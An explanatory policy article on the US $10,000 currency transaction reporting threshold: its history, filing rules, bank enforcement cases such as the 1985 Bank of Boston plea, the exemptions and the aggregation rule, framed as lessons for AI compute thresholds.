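# Fixed reporting thresholds and structuring: the $10,000 currency transaction report and its lessons for compute thresholds

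## What the currency transaction report is and where the $10,000 line came from

A currency transaction report (CTR) is a form that banks and other financial institutions in the United States send to the federal government when a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The requirement comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), a 1970 law under which financial institutions keep records and report to the Treasury Department. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers the law and collects the forms. Investigators search them for signs of money laundering, tax evasion and other crimes. The Treasury set the $10,000 figure by regulation in 1972 and has not changed it since.

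The $10,000 figure is a reporting threshold, an amount above which someone must report a transaction or activity to the authorities. A customer may deposit $50,000 in cash as freely as $500, and the only legal difference is that the bank must file a report on the larger deposit. Congress later applied the same device to company mergers, and lawmakers have more recently applied it to the training of AI models, measuring computation instead of dollars.

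### Filing a report

Banks, casinos and money services businesses (MSBs, non-bank firms such as check cashers, currency exchangers and money transmitters) must file CTRs, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress. The current rule, *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers deposits, withdrawals, exchanges of currency and any other payment or transfer involving more than $10,000 in cash. It also applies to the Postal Service, except for stamp sales. A deposit of exactly $10,000 does not require a report. A wire transfer of $1 million does not require one either, because the rule covers only physical money.

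Suppose the assistant manager of a restaurant brings $12,400 of weekend takings to the bank on a Monday. GAO divides the bank's work into four steps. The bank first detects that it must file a report, often through an automated alert. It then verifies the identity of the conductor, meaning the person who carries out the transaction, here the assistant manager. Next it collects identifying information on the conductor and on any beneficiary the conductor is acting for, here the restaurant. Finally it files the form electronically with FinCEN, which has accepted only electronic filings since April 2013. The form is due by the 15th calendar day after the transaction. BankersOnline, a website for bank compliance staff, lists the same deadline in its summary of FinCEN's 1995 guidance.

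The form has 57 fields. Some hold up to 999 entries, so a single report can cover hundreds of people or locations. A bank cannot file without completing the fields FinCEN treats as critical, including the name, address and identification number of each person involved. Other fields, such as telephone number, occupation, gender and industry code, are formally optional, but FinCEN expects a bank to complete them if it directly knows the answer. In fiscal years 2019 to 2023, banks entered an occupation or business type in 85 percent of reports and a gender in 77 percent.

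Investigators probably do not want all of this information. FinCEN cut the information on the form by about 30 percent in 1995, but later added fields when it designed its database for electronic filing, saying that law enforcement had asked for them. GAO surveyed the law enforcement agencies with direct access to the reports and estimated that about 60 percent rarely or never used the gender field and about 75 percent rarely or never used the industry code, while 94 percent used account numbers at least occasionally. The agencies were describing their own use, and only 60 percent of them responded, but the differences between fields are large enough to hold even if the estimates are well off. GAO recommended that FinCEN drop the optional fields that investigators seldom use.

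In 1972 the forms went to the Commissioner of Internal Revenue, and the Treasury could share their contents with other agencies only in some instances and in confidence. Access is now much broader. Some 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies have agreements with FinCEN that let them search its database directly, and FinCEN's search tool records what they open. Financial regulators and intelligence agencies also use the database. As of March 2023, nine federal agencies could download the data into their own systems and combine it with other records. FinCEN does not track what happens to the reports in those systems, although the agencies must keep access logs. A police department without an agreement can ask FinCEN, or a coordinating agency in its state, to run a search.

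### Where the line came from

The 1970 Act set no dollar amount for reporting domestic cash transactions, though it did set one for a different report, which people had to file when they moved more than $5,000 in currency or similar instruments across the US border. For cash transactions inside the country, Congress left the Secretary of the Treasury to specify which ones banks should report, with the general aim that the reports be highly useful in criminal, tax or regulatory investigations. The U.S. Supreme Court later remarked that the Act would have imposed no penalties on anyone if the Secretary had issued no regulations. People nonetheless often date the CTR itself to 1970. In FinCEN's *Treasury Issues Revised Currency Transaction Report (CTR)* (1995), for example, Stanley Morris spoke of the "25-year history" of the filing requirement, which was the age of the Act.

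Verafin's *Deconstructing the Currency Transaction Report* (2020), an article from a company that sells anti-money-laundering software, traces the threshold through the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its regulations. On June 10, 1971, the Treasury proposed that banks report cash transactions of more than $5,000. The final rule, published on April 5, 1972, set the amount at $10,000. Nobody seems to know why it doubled. Verafin's researcher asked the Treasury for the file under the Freedom of Information Act, but neither the Treasury nor the National Archives had anything, and each suggested trying the other.

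The proposed $5,000 matches the amount Congress had chosen for the border, so the Treasury may have taken it from there. The same regulations originally required banks to copy every check, but after a task force consulted banks and trade associations, the Treasury limited the copying to checks above $100. Banks may have won a similar concession on cash, though no document has turned up to confirm it.

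The Treasury had already set a $10,000 threshold in 1945. On June 5 of that year, it used the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime law of 1917, to require monthly reports from financial institutions. The reports had to list cash transactions of $1,000 or more in bills of $50 and up, and transactions of $10,000 or more in bills of any size. But banks could use their judgment and leave out any transaction they thought normal for the customer. So when the American Bankers Association, the banks' trade group, referred to the "nearly 80-year-old" reporting requirement in a 2024 comment letter to FinCEN, it was largely right about the figure but less so about the requirement.

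It is less clear what banks had to report after February 1952, when the Treasury amended the rule. According to Verafin, they now had to report every transaction of $10,000 or more, and every transaction of $2,500 or more in bills of $100 and up, whatever they thought of the customer. They also had to report transactions of any size that seemed unusual for the customer's business. The title of a Federal Reserve Bank of New York circular from the same day as the amendment, *Reports of Large and Unusual Currency Transactions, Amended Instructions* (1952), fits this account. In 1974, however, the U.S. Supreme Court mentioned only the duty to report unusual transactions and described the old reports as resting on the institution's judgment. Verafin quotes the regulation, so it is probably more reliable on the text. The Court's summary may be closer to what banks did, since the Treasury was reluctant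 to enforce the rules. According to a passage in the Congressional Record about hearings of December 1968, the department had "never felt fully confident" that the rules had enough basis in statute.

The $10,000 figure seems to date from 1945, a mandatory version of it from 1952, and a rule that the Treasury felt able to enforce from 1972. The inflation-adjusted figure depends on which starting date is used. GAO, counting from 1972, gets about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, and the bankers, counting from the 1940s, get nearly $170,000.

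The purpose of the line is clearer than its origin. Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the BSA in court within weeks of the final rule, and the Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to the Court, Congress valued reports of "large and unusual currency transactions" as a way to uncover crime, and wanted "more definite standards" for deciding which transactions were unusual. The Court also called the transactions that banks had to report "abnormally large". On this view, the government wanted to know about unusual cash transactions, and in 1972 a sum above $10,000 was unusual enough for the amount alone to serve as the test.

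The 1972 rule still left room for judgment. The Treasury exempted an established customer's transactions if the amounts were "commensurate with the customary conduct" of that customer's business, a phrase taken almost unchanged from the older regulations. But while a bank that filed nothing under the 1945 rule could always answer that it had found nothing odd, after 1972 it had to file unless it could fit the customer within an exemption. No one presented the $10,000 amount as permanent, either. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, counsel told the Court at oral argument that banks had to report all $10,000 currency transactions "automatically", but added that this was the rule "currently in force" and that the Act and the regulations allowed the Treasury to change the amount.

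### Reports with and without suspicion

The 1952 rule combined a fixed amount with a duty to report whatever looked odd, but each now has its own report. In 1992 Congress authorized the Treasury to require a suspicious activity report (SAR), which an institution files when it suspects a crime. SAR rules often have a dollar floor too, but the institution must also judge whether the transaction is suspicious. Under the mutual fund rule in *31 C.F.R. Subpart B*, the transaction must involve at least $5,000 and the fund must know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from illegal activity.

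Nobody has to judge whether a transaction is suspicious before filing a CTR. The bank reports the restaurant's $12,400 to FinCEN even if it has known the owner for thirty years. Under 1995 guidance on the website of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, institutions should not use the CTR to signal suspicion. If a cash transaction above $10,000 also looks suspicious, the institution files both a CTR and a SAR. So if the restaurant closed for renovation but the same deposits continued, the bank would have to file a CTR because of the amount and very likely a SAR because a closed restaurant should have no takings. If a student with no visible income deposited $7,000 in cash, the bank might have to file a SAR but not a CTR.

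The American Bankers Association regards the double filing as duplication. It argues that a report on an ordinary, lawful transaction cannot be "highly useful" against financial crime, and that suspicious transactions reach FinCEN by SAR anyway. The argument has some merit, because the CTR began as a way of finding unusual transactions, and since 1992 the government has had another report for that purpose. GAO observes that the Treasury did little to trim the CTR once SARs existed. But a SAR is filed only if an employee notices something and decides to act on it. A CTR does not depend on the teller's alertness or the bank's willingness to report a profitable customer, and it lets an investigator look up cash dealings that nobody found strange at the time. How often that happens is an empirical question, and the answer affects both whether to have a threshold and how high to set it.

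### Erosion and splitting

A fixed amount is easy to apply. The teller doesn't have to judge whether a crime is involved, and an examiner can check afterwards whether the bank complied. The drawbacks are that the threshold stays the same as conditions change and that everyone knows what it is.

Erosion is the drift in what a fixed threshold catches as prices, volumes or technology change. Suppose a hardware store deposited $2,000 in cash every Monday in 1972, far below the $10,000 line. Prices rose a little more than sevenfold between then and 2023, so selling the same quantity of goods for cash would produce a Monday deposit of about $14,600 in 2023. The bank would then file a CTR every week unless it exempted the store. The business would be no more suspicious than before, and no official would have decided that the government needed reports on hardware stores. Drift can also remove the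 store from the reports if most customers switch to cards and its cash deposits shrink, but that change is no more evidence about whether the store launders money.

Someone with $18,000 in cash who wants to avoid a CTR can deliberately split it, buying a $9,000 cashier's check (a check that the bank draws on its own funds) on Monday and another on Tuesday. The Treasury considered a similar case in an administrative ruling (*31 C.F.R. Appendix A to Part 103*) and concluded that the bank did not have to file a CTR, because the cash had not exceeded $10,000 in any one business day. The bank would have had to file if the customer had bought more than $10,000 of checks on the same day, even if each check was for less than $10,000.

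Adding up a day's transactions thus catches people who split their cash within one day, but not those who spread it over several days. For the latter, the law relies on two other rules. Splitting transactions to avoid a report is itself a crime, known as structuring, and a bank that notices a suspicious run of cash transactions just under $10,000 must file a suspicious activity report (SAR).

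## How banks were brought to file, and the Bank of Boston case

For the first thirteen years of the $10,000 rule, many banks filed few reports or none. In 1975 the government received about 3,400 CTRs, according to a Treasury letter printed in GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981). That was fewer than one for every four of the country's roughly 15,000 banks. In the table below, the 1980 figure comes from the same letter, the 1984 and 1985 figures come from monthly counts in GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986), and the 1992 figure comes from GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993).

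| Year | CTRs filed (approximate) | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3,400 | 280 |
| 1980 | 220,000 | 18,000 |
| 1984 | 700,000 | 59,000 |
| 1985 | 1.8 million | 153,000 |
| 1992 | 9 million | 750,000 |

During the lawsuit over the BSA, a court order kept the Treasury from enforcing the rule from July 1972 until the Supreme Court upheld it in April 1974. This explains the first two years but not the decade after that.

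### Why banks filed so little

The Treasury left bank examinations to the agencies that already supervised banks, such as the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates nationally chartered banks. In 1973 it gave these agencies a checklist. By the end of 1976 they had cited 197 of some 32,000 banks, savings associations and credit unions for failing to file a CTR. The Treasury took the low number as a sign that banks were complying.

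The checklist was a poor test. GAO staff accompanied examiners to 17 institutions and found that the procedures never required examiners to look at a CTR. Until July 1980, banks did not have to keep copies of the CTRs they filed. If an examiner asked about a large withdrawal, the banker could reply that the bank had exempted the customer or had probably filed.

In 1980 the regulators tried a more thorough method from the Federal Reserve's New York district. Examiners went through two weeks of a bank's transactions and checked whether it had reported them. They found about ten times as many violations as with the usual procedure, some of them at banks that had passed earlier examinations. But the method could take eight times as long, and the regulators settled for a less demanding one. A computer search by the Customs Service had already suggested that as many as half of the Federal Reserve's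 member banks filed no reports in the first three months of 1978. That evidence is weaker, because many forms did not identify the bank properly and some small banks may have had nothing to report.

Banks also had good reason to be unsure what to report, because the 1972 exemption for established customers did not explain which businesses might qualify. Two New York banks of similar size, with similar customers and exemption policies, filed about 5,000 and 2,000 reports in 1979. A Florida institution filed none and instead recorded every large transaction in a log, which contained the names of about 50 people allegedly involved in drug trafficking. In July 1980 the Treasury narrowed the exemptions, told banks to keep copies of their reports for five years, and cut the time for filing from 45 days to 15, though it had known about the flaws since 1975. For most of this period, one official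 at Treasury headquarters ran the program alongside other duties.

A bank that ignored the rule ran little risk. By the end of 1984, the Treasury had collected civil penalties from only seven institutions, about $800,000 in all. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had recommended penalties in 12 cases by 1981, and the Treasury had imposed none. In October 1984 the President's Commission on Organized Crime, in *The Cash Connection*, called the penalties "far too lenient". The maximum civil penalty was $1,000 per violation unless the government could show a pattern of violations. The commission compared this with the sums launderers handled. Staff at the Great American Bank, for example, took a fee for processing cash without filing reports, and the bank laundered more than $94 million for three drug organizations between December 1982 and April 1984.

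The supervisors were unenthusiastic about the work, partly because they saw few signs that anyone used the reports. Investigators told GAO that they seldom used the reports because banks filed so few and filled them in so badly. Of the 27 federal field offices that GAO visited in 1980, only nine had used the reports in more than five cases. GAO thought the reporting requirement might not be worth keeping, and recommended that it lapse in 1984 unless Congress voted to renew it.

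### The plea of February 1985

The case against the First National Bank of Boston, usually known as the Bank of Boston, grew out of an investigation into organized crime. A September 1983 affidavit in Boston federal court described how members of the Angiulo family, who faced racketeering and loan-sharking charges, frequently used the bank to dispose of cash. Some bought cashier's checks there. While investigating the family, a federal strike force discovered much larger unreported dealings, in which the bank exchanged large amounts of cash with foreign banks, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Boston bank says it misread law that led to record-setting fine*.

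On February 7, 1985, the bank pleaded guilty to a felony, admitting that it had willfully failed to report $1.22 billion in cash transactions with nine foreign banks from 1980 to 1984. The Los Angeles Times (1985) described the bank as the largest in New England and the sixteenth-largest in the country. The $1.22 billion is the total value of those transactions, not an estimate of criminal money. The bank maintained that the foreign banks had initiated every transaction.

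The court fined the bank $500,000, which was the maximum and also the largest fine any bank had paid for breaking the currency reporting laws. The bank earned $164.1 million in 1984, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bank of Boston reassures shareholders*, so the fine came to a little more than one day's earnings.

Bank officials called the failure "a simple mistake" and said they had misread the law. This is hard to reconcile with a guilty plea to a willful offense, but it isn't absurd. The duty to report these particular transactions was fairly new, and several other large banks had also failed to report them. *Bank integrity*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial on the case, dated the duty to 1980. Still, the explanation cannot excuse the four years in which neither the bank's own auditors nor the government's examiners stopped the failure.

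Separately, the bank had accepted $7.3 million in cash over four years from relatives of Gennaro Angiulo, whom law enforcement officials considered the head of New England's most powerful crime network, and had filed no reports on it. The bank had put two companies tied to the family on its list of exempt customers, which was meant for ordinary businesses with a regular need to handle cash. William Brown, the bank's chairman, told a Senate hearing in March that this had been an honest mistake and "very poor judgment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senators Assail ‘Abysmal’ Enforcement of U.S. Laws Against Cash-Laundering*.

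The Angiulo deposits were worth less than one percent of the foreign shipments, and the bank insisted that the two were unrelated. But newspapers reported them together, and the connection with a crime family probably alarmed other banks far more than a dispute about foreign currency shipments would have. The senators at the March hearing criticized both the bank and the government, and the chairman of the House Banking Committee asked the Comptroller of the Currency to explain how his office had monitored the bank. Brown then announced at the annual meeting that the bank had found another $110 million in unreported transactions, with banks in Canada and Haiti.

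### Crocker and the other disclosures

Shawmut Bank of Boston, the city's third largest, began checking its own records on the day of the guilty plea. It found that it had failed to report $191.2 million in cash transactions with foreign banks over five years and told federal officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Bank in Boston Admits Currency Error*. By May 1986, more than 60 banks had come forward voluntarily and the Treasury had cited 18, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

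Crocker National Bank of San Francisco, the country's eleventh-largest bank, received the largest penalty of 1985. In August it agreed to pay $2.25 million for failing to report 7,877 cash transactions between 1980 and 1984. Time put their value at $3.9 billion, more than three times the Bank of Boston total, and reported that most were transfers of US currency from six banks in Hong Kong. The Treasury's enforcement chief, John Walker, said he had no evidence that Crocker had deliberately laundered money. The penalty came to about $286 per violation, well below even the old maximum of $1,000.

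Riggs National Bank in Washington paid $269,750 for 1,226 violations. A Riggs spokesman said that most of them involved bulk trades of foreign currency with dealers and foreign banks (Zagaris 1985, *Riggs National Bank Is Latest Bank to Be Fined Under BSA*). In January 1986 the Treasury fined Bank of America $4.75 million for some 17,000 violations. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that these were widespread throughout the bank's branches (*B of A Fined $4.75 Million for Not Reporting Cash Dealings*), so a misreading of one provision on foreign banks could not account for them. The case was also one of the few that government examiners uncovered, after a team from the Comptroller's office conducted an exhaustive review in the spring and summer of 1985.

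### Did enforcement produce the rise in filings?

Filings climbed within weeks of the plea. The government received 63,000 CTRs in February 1985, 76,000 in March, 127,000 in April and 255,000 in December. By the following February the monthly figure exceeded 270,000, according to IRS numbers in the Los Angeles Times' *Banks quadrupled their reports of cash transfers* (1986). Treasury and IRS officials told GAO that enforcement had directly caused the increase. GAO did not test the claim. A clean test would have been difficult because every bank heard about the case at the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

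The other possible causes do not explain the 1985 jump in filings very well. Filings grew by an average of about a third a year between 1980 and 1984, probably helped by the 1980 rule changes and a large federal investigation of cash moving through Florida banks, but in 1985 they doubled in two months. The $10,000 threshold did not change, and prices rose by less than 4 percent that year. The Treasury brought casinos under the rule in 1985, but even in 1992 banks filed virtually all of the reports.

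The higher civil penalty is a more serious alternative explanation, but it had little visible effect on its own. Congress raised the maximum from $1,000 to $10,000 per violation in October 1984, yet filings in January and February 1985 were only slightly above the 1984 average. Banks may have taken the new maximum more seriously once they had seen a prosecution.

Most of the extra reports must have covered ordinary customers' cash rather than foreign shipments. Banks all over the country could have been reporting that cash for years. In December 1985 alone, banks filed 192,000 more reports than in February, whereas Crocker, Riggs and Bank of America had about 26,000 violations between them over several years.

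So the officials were probably right that enforcement produced the jump in filings, if "enforcement" means one well-publicized conviction and the fear of being next. Routine supervision had hardly changed. The Treasury imposed no civil penalties in 1985 until June, when filings had already doubled. Most of the 76 reviews it opened that year began with a bank's own confession, and only one began with a referral from a regulator. The new Treasury office in charge of enforcement had four professional posts, two of them vacant in June 1986. As late as 1992, GAO found that the office had no system to ensure it acted on recommendations in penalty cases.

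The later growth in filings is harder to credit to the Bank of Boston case. Monthly filings nearly tripled again between early 1986 and 1992, but by then Congress had passed the 1986 Act against money laundering and deliberate splitting. It had also raised the maximum civil penalty to $25,000, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Bank Fined $950,000 Over Cash Reporting* (1992). Prices had risen by more than a quarter, which pushed more ordinary deposits over the threshold.

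The larger number of reports also doesn't show that banks were reporting the right things. A bank that can be fined for each missing report but not for an unnecessary one will tend to file when in doubt, even on customers it could have exempted. In 1992 businesses accounted for about 90 percent of the reports, and more than half of all reports were for $20,000 or less. In *Money Laundering* (1994), GAO told Congress that banks could file far fewer reports without harming law enforcement.

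The government was not ready to process all the reports it received. The IRS had set up its data center in Detroit to process about 60,000 forms a month. Between January 1985 and March 1986, the backlog grew from 196,000 forms to 1.3 million, and an investigator who searched the database that March found no forms that had arrived after October. The center brought in temporary staff and contractors and cleared the backlog at the end of May.

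## Exempting routine customers and the volume of reports

By April 1993 banks had filed nearly 50 million CTRs, and GAO thought the total could double within three years. It told Congress in March 1994 that the volume made the reports slow and expensive to analyze, and that many covered routine business transactions that banks could have exempted. Later that year Congress passed the Money Laundering Suppression Act, which required the Treasury to reduce the number of reports through exemptions.

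The 1972 exemption had left much to the banks' judgment, as the Bank of Boston case showed, but the 1994 Act was more specific. The Treasury had to exempt other banks, government bodies and any type of business whose reports had "little or no value for law enforcement purposes". It could also let banks exempt other businesses that often dealt in large amounts of cash, on conditions it set. The Treasury wrote the rules for the two groups in separate phases, so bankers call them Phase I and Phase II exemptions. The main rules date from 1997 and 1998, though the Federal Register (2008) lists five rulemakings between 1996 and 2000.

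### How a bank exempts a customer

Phase I covers banks, government bodies, companies listed on the major national stock exchanges and most subsidiaries those companies control. FinCEN included listed companies because it doubted that anyone could detect money laundering or tax evasion at such large businesses from their CTRs alone. These companies also have auditors and other controls.

Phase II covers unlisted businesses. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the business must have had an account at the bank for at least two months, must frequently deal in more than $10,000 of cash, and must be organized or registered in the United States. A bank can skip the two-month wait if it assesses the customer's risk and reasonably believes the customer has a legitimate reason for its cash dealings (FDIC, 2024). Phase II also covers payroll customers, firms that frequently withdraw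 more than $10,000 to pay their employees in cash.

Lines of business that are ineligible for Phase II include selling cars or boats, practicing law or medicine, running a pawnshop, most gambling, and acting as a financial institution. But under guidance from FinCEN (2009), a business that does several things can still qualify if no more than 50 percent of its annual gross revenue comes from ineligible activities.

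The table shows the paperwork for each type of customer, as GAO described it in 2024.

| Customer | Phase | Designation report | Annual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks operating in the US | I | No | No |
| Government bodies | I | No | No |
| Listed companies and certain subsidiaries | I | Yes | Yes |
| Unlisted businesses within the 50 percent limit | II | Yes | Yes |
| Payroll customers | II | Yes | Yes |

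The bank files the designation report once, to tell FinCEN that it has exempted the customer. It must then check once a year that the customer still qualifies. For Phase II customers, it must also review how it monitors their accounts for suspicious activity, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use. The bank stops filing CTRs on an exempt customer, but it must still file a SAR if the customer's activity looks suspicious.

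Suppose a family grocery store sells $2.5 million of food a year, mostly to people who pay by card, and also cashes paychecks. Every Friday it withdraws $60,000 in cash for the paychecks, so the bank files 52 CTRs a year. The store has banked there for years and is registered in its state, so it meets the basic Phase II conditions. But cashing checks is probably an ineligible activity, because check cashers count as financial institutions under the BSA, so the bank still has to work out how much of the store's revenue comes from it.

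The store cashes about $3.1 million of checks a year and earns about $62,000 from its 2 percent fee. That is between 2 and 3 percent of its revenue, far below the limit. But if an examiner counted the full value of the checks instead of the fees, check cashing would make up more than half of the total and the store would fail the test. Counting only the fees is the more natural reading of "revenue", since the rest of the money belongs to the customers. The bank also needs evidence for these figures, such as a tax return. If the bank is satisfied, it files one designation report, stops filing the weekly CTRs and checks the figures again the next year.

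### Why banks often file instead

Many banks don't exempt customers who qualify. For its 2008 report, GAO surveyed 680 of the 3,880 institutions that had filed at least 120 CTRs in 2006, and 68 percent responded. While 83 percent had customers eligible for Phase II, only 49 percent said they always or usually exempted them. The figures for Phase I were similar, at 77 and 45 percent.

The most common reason for not using Phase II was the 50 percent test. To apply it, some banks searched financial statements and tax records, while others just asked the customer and made a note in the file. Federal regulators disagreed on whether a letter from the customer vouching for its own revenue was enough. Officials at two of them told GAO that it might be, depending on the circumstances, while officials at two others said that a letter alone would not be.

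Banks were probably more afraid of examiners than the record justified. In 2006, three of the regulators conducted 5,187 examinations and cited 113 violations involving exemptions. FinCEN took 110 enforcement actions related to exemptions between 1997 and 2006, and only four included fines. These numbers may be low partly because banks avoided doubtful cases. Still, banks had little to gain from taking even a small risk. One very large bank, which filed more than 150,000 CTRs in 2006, refused to grant any new Phase II exemptions.

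Paperwork also deterred banks from exempting customers. Banks had to renew each Phase II exemption every two years on top of the annual review, and one very large bank renewed all of its 1,900 exemptions every year because it was afraid of missing one that was due. Banks even had to file forms and conduct annual reviews to exempt other banks and government agencies. Some didn't, and in 2006 banks filed almost 87,000 CTRs on other depository institutions and about 45,000 on government bodies. These reports were among the least useful, though they made up less than 1 percent of the year's total.

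FinCEN accepted most of GAO's recommendations and amended the rules in December 2008 and again in 2012. Banks no longer have to file designation reports or conduct annual reviews for other banks and government bodies. FinCEN also dropped the requirement to renew exemptions every two years and cut the minimum account history for Phase II from twelve months to two. A FinCEN study in 2010 suggested that the changes may have reduced filings in 2009.

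But banks remained reluctant to use exemptions. When GAO interviewed 13 banks and credit unions and 11 industry groups for its 2024 audit, large and regional banks generally said they made little use of exemptions because filing reports was quicker, cheaper and safer. Many smaller institutions said few of their business customers qualified. FinCEN had said in 2008 that banks could rely on notes they already kept for other BSA purposes, but some bankers still thought they needed more documentation. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but their answers were consistent with the larger 2008 survey.

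Whether an exemption is worth the effort depends on how much a CTR costs to file, and estimates vary widely. GAO calculated an average of about $3.40 per report from FinCEN's estimate of the total burden in 2019. Three of the banks and credit unions GAO interviewed found FinCEN's estimates reasonable, but others put the cost at $10 to $81, mainly because managers and compliance staff spend time reviewing each form.

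Both sides may be roughly right, because the cost per report depends heavily on the size of the bank. In GAO's 2008 report, a bank that filed almost 1 million CTRs a year put its staff costs at $5.4 million, or a little over $5 each. A bank that filed just under 5,000 spent about $15 each, and one that filed 65 spent about $30. A few very large banks file most of the reports, so the average cost per report is close to theirs and well below that of a typical small bank.

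At $3.40 each, the grocery store's 52 reports would cost the bank about $177 a year. Reviewing the store's tax returns could easily take that much in a compliance officer's wages, so a large bank has good reason to keep filing. At $30 each, the reports would cost $1,560, and the bank would have a much stronger reason to exempt the store. But the banks with the highest cost per report often have few customers to exempt.

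### The growth in filings

Filings rose from about 9 million in 1992 to 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002, about 15 million in 2006 and 20.9 million in fiscal year 2023. The exemptions may have slowed this growth but did not stop it. Inflation probably contributed, and some bankers told GAO that software now catches reportable transactions that tellers used to miss.

Much of what banks report also falls outside the exemptions. In fiscal year 2023, CTRs named nearly 11 million business customers, while the two main US stock exchanges listed about 6,000 companies. Casinos and money services businesses cannot use the exemptions. Banks cannot exempt private individuals, who seem to account for much of the growth in reports. About 900,000 reports concerned individuals in 1992, while about 6.6 million a year named no business from fiscal year 2014 to 2023. Some of that increase may not be real,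 because a report on a sole proprietor sometimes names only the owner, but the increase is too large for the exemptions to have offset.

### How many reports investigators open

For its 2024 audit, GAO obtained records of all 167.5 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. It matched them with FinCEN's log of each time law enforcement users opened or downloaded one through FinCEN's online portal. Over the ten years, users accessed about 9.1 million of the reports, or 5.4 percent. Even among reports filed in 2014, which had been available longest, users had accessed only 7.6 percent by the end of 2023.

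The portal log leaves out searches of the copies that some agencies keep on their own systems. GAO therefore combined the portal data with records from five agencies' systems, but only for fiscal year 2023. That year, law enforcement accessed between 3.9 and 4.2 million of the reports filed since 2014, or less than 3 percent. This share is lower than the portal figure because it covers one year of access instead of ten. Nobody knows what share of CTRs law enforcement has ever accessed on any system, but it must be higher than 5.4 percent and could be much higher.

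Access also varied by industry. The last column of the table covers the portal and the agencies' own systems, except the FBI's.

| Industry named in the report | CTRs filed, 2014–2023 | Accessed through the portal, 2014–2023 | Accessed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and beverage retailers | 8.7 million | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Restaurants and bars | 8.5 million | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Gas stations | 7.5 million | 3.7% | 1.5% |
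| Vehicle and parts dealers | 4.5 million | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Credit and related businesses | 4.4 million | 7.4% | 2.9% |
| Durable goods wholesalers | 2.3 million | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| All CTRs | 167.5 million | 5.4% | 2.3% |

More than 60 percent of CTRs had no industry code, so these rates may not hold for those reports. The type of institution that filed the report made a larger difference. In 2023, law enforcement accessed nearly 10 percent of the reports that money services businesses had filed since 2019, but less than 3 percent of those from banks and credit unions. Tax investigators said reports from money services businesses were particularly useful in fraud cases. For example, a business owner who takes customers' checks to a check casher may be hiding the income.

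However, "accessed" is a poor measure of use and can overstate it, because a portal user can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them. The system that IRS criminal investigators use records an access whenever someone loads a page that includes information from a CTR, even if the person never looks at that information. Reports naming more than 500 people or businesses had a 95 percent chance of being accessed through the portal, probably because they match so many searches. Some officials told GAO that such reports are hard to interpret and tend to produce false matches.

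It can also understate use. The portal shows some details from each CTR in its search results and records nothing if an investigator reads only those. An investigator who downloads a report and passes it around the office counts only once. A search that finds no CTRs can also help. A Florida official told GAO for its 2008 study that a lack of CTRs had supported her agency's suspicion that certain laundromats, dry cleaners and travel agencies were laundering millions of dollars. Without the designation report, an investigator could not easily tell an exempt business from one that was keeping its cash away from banks, which is a good reason to keep the report.

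From the survey that also asked about the form's fields, GAO estimated that 91 percent of agencies considered CTRs very or somewhat important to their investigations or prosecutions. About 47 percent searched them as standard practice in every case. These figures are compatible with the low access rates because an agency can depend on a database while opening very few of its records.

The survey is weaker evidence that the government needs all the reports. The agencies do not pay for them, and only about 13 percent track how they use them. An estimated 90 percent could have used SARs instead, and 64 percent could have done so about as efficiently. Yet 75 percent said that abolishing CTRs and relying on SARs would harm their work. Those answers are hard to reconcile unless investigators want CTRs mainly for people on whom no bank has filed a SAR.

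The industry figures only modestly support wider exemptions. Food retailers, restaurants and gas stations appeared in about 15 percent of the CTRs filed over the decade and about 10 percent of those accessed in 2023. Exempting all of these businesses would therefore remove a fair number of reports that someone had at least accessed, and investigators use CTRs to find shops that underreport their cash sales.

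A narrower exemption for businesses that a bank knows well and considers low-risk would probably lose less useful information. Officials from IRS Criminal Investigation, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations told GAO that they would support one for businesses such as well-established restaurants and gas stations. IRS Criminal Investigation officials took this view even though the agency opposes a higher threshold, which would remove far more reports. But a new exemption would do little to reduce reporting if banks found it as hard to document as the 50 percent test. FinCEN agreed with GAO that it should reduce the number of unused reports. Congress told the Treasury to finish a review of the reporting requirements, including the exemptions, by January 2022, but the Treasury had not done so as of July 2024.

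## Adding up several cash transactions in one day

Since 1987, banks have had to add up related cash transactions made within a day, which regulators call aggregation. According to GAO, the rule was aimed at customers who split their cash to avoid a CTR. But banks must add up the transactions whatever the customer's reason for making them. A florist who makes three deposits because her till keeps filling up triggers the same report as a drug dealer who makes three to keep each one under $10,000. Only the separate crime of structuring requires that the customer intended to avoid the report.

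### The parts of the rule

*Aggregation*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its current regulations), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and that they total more than $10,000 coming in, or more than $10,000 going out, during one business day.

A bank and all its domestic branches count as one institution, and so do a firm and its agents. In a ruling titled *Currency Transaction Reporting*, FinCEN considered a licensed firm whose two agents had each handled a cash transaction without knowing about the other's. The firm knew about both, so it had to file. Transactions at different institutions are not added together, so someone who deposits $6,000 at each of two banks on the same day triggers no CTR at either.

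The form instructions in FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Currency Transaction Report (BSA-CTR)* define the business day as the calendar day, except at casinos, which use the gaming day they keep their books by. Deposits on successive days are therefore not added together, a gap that Canada narrows by counting over 24 hours. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count as received on the next business day, so a bank may have to report a business that never took in $10,000 in a day. If a restaurant drops $3,500 into the bank's night box on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, the bank treats all $10,500 as Monday's cash and has to file.

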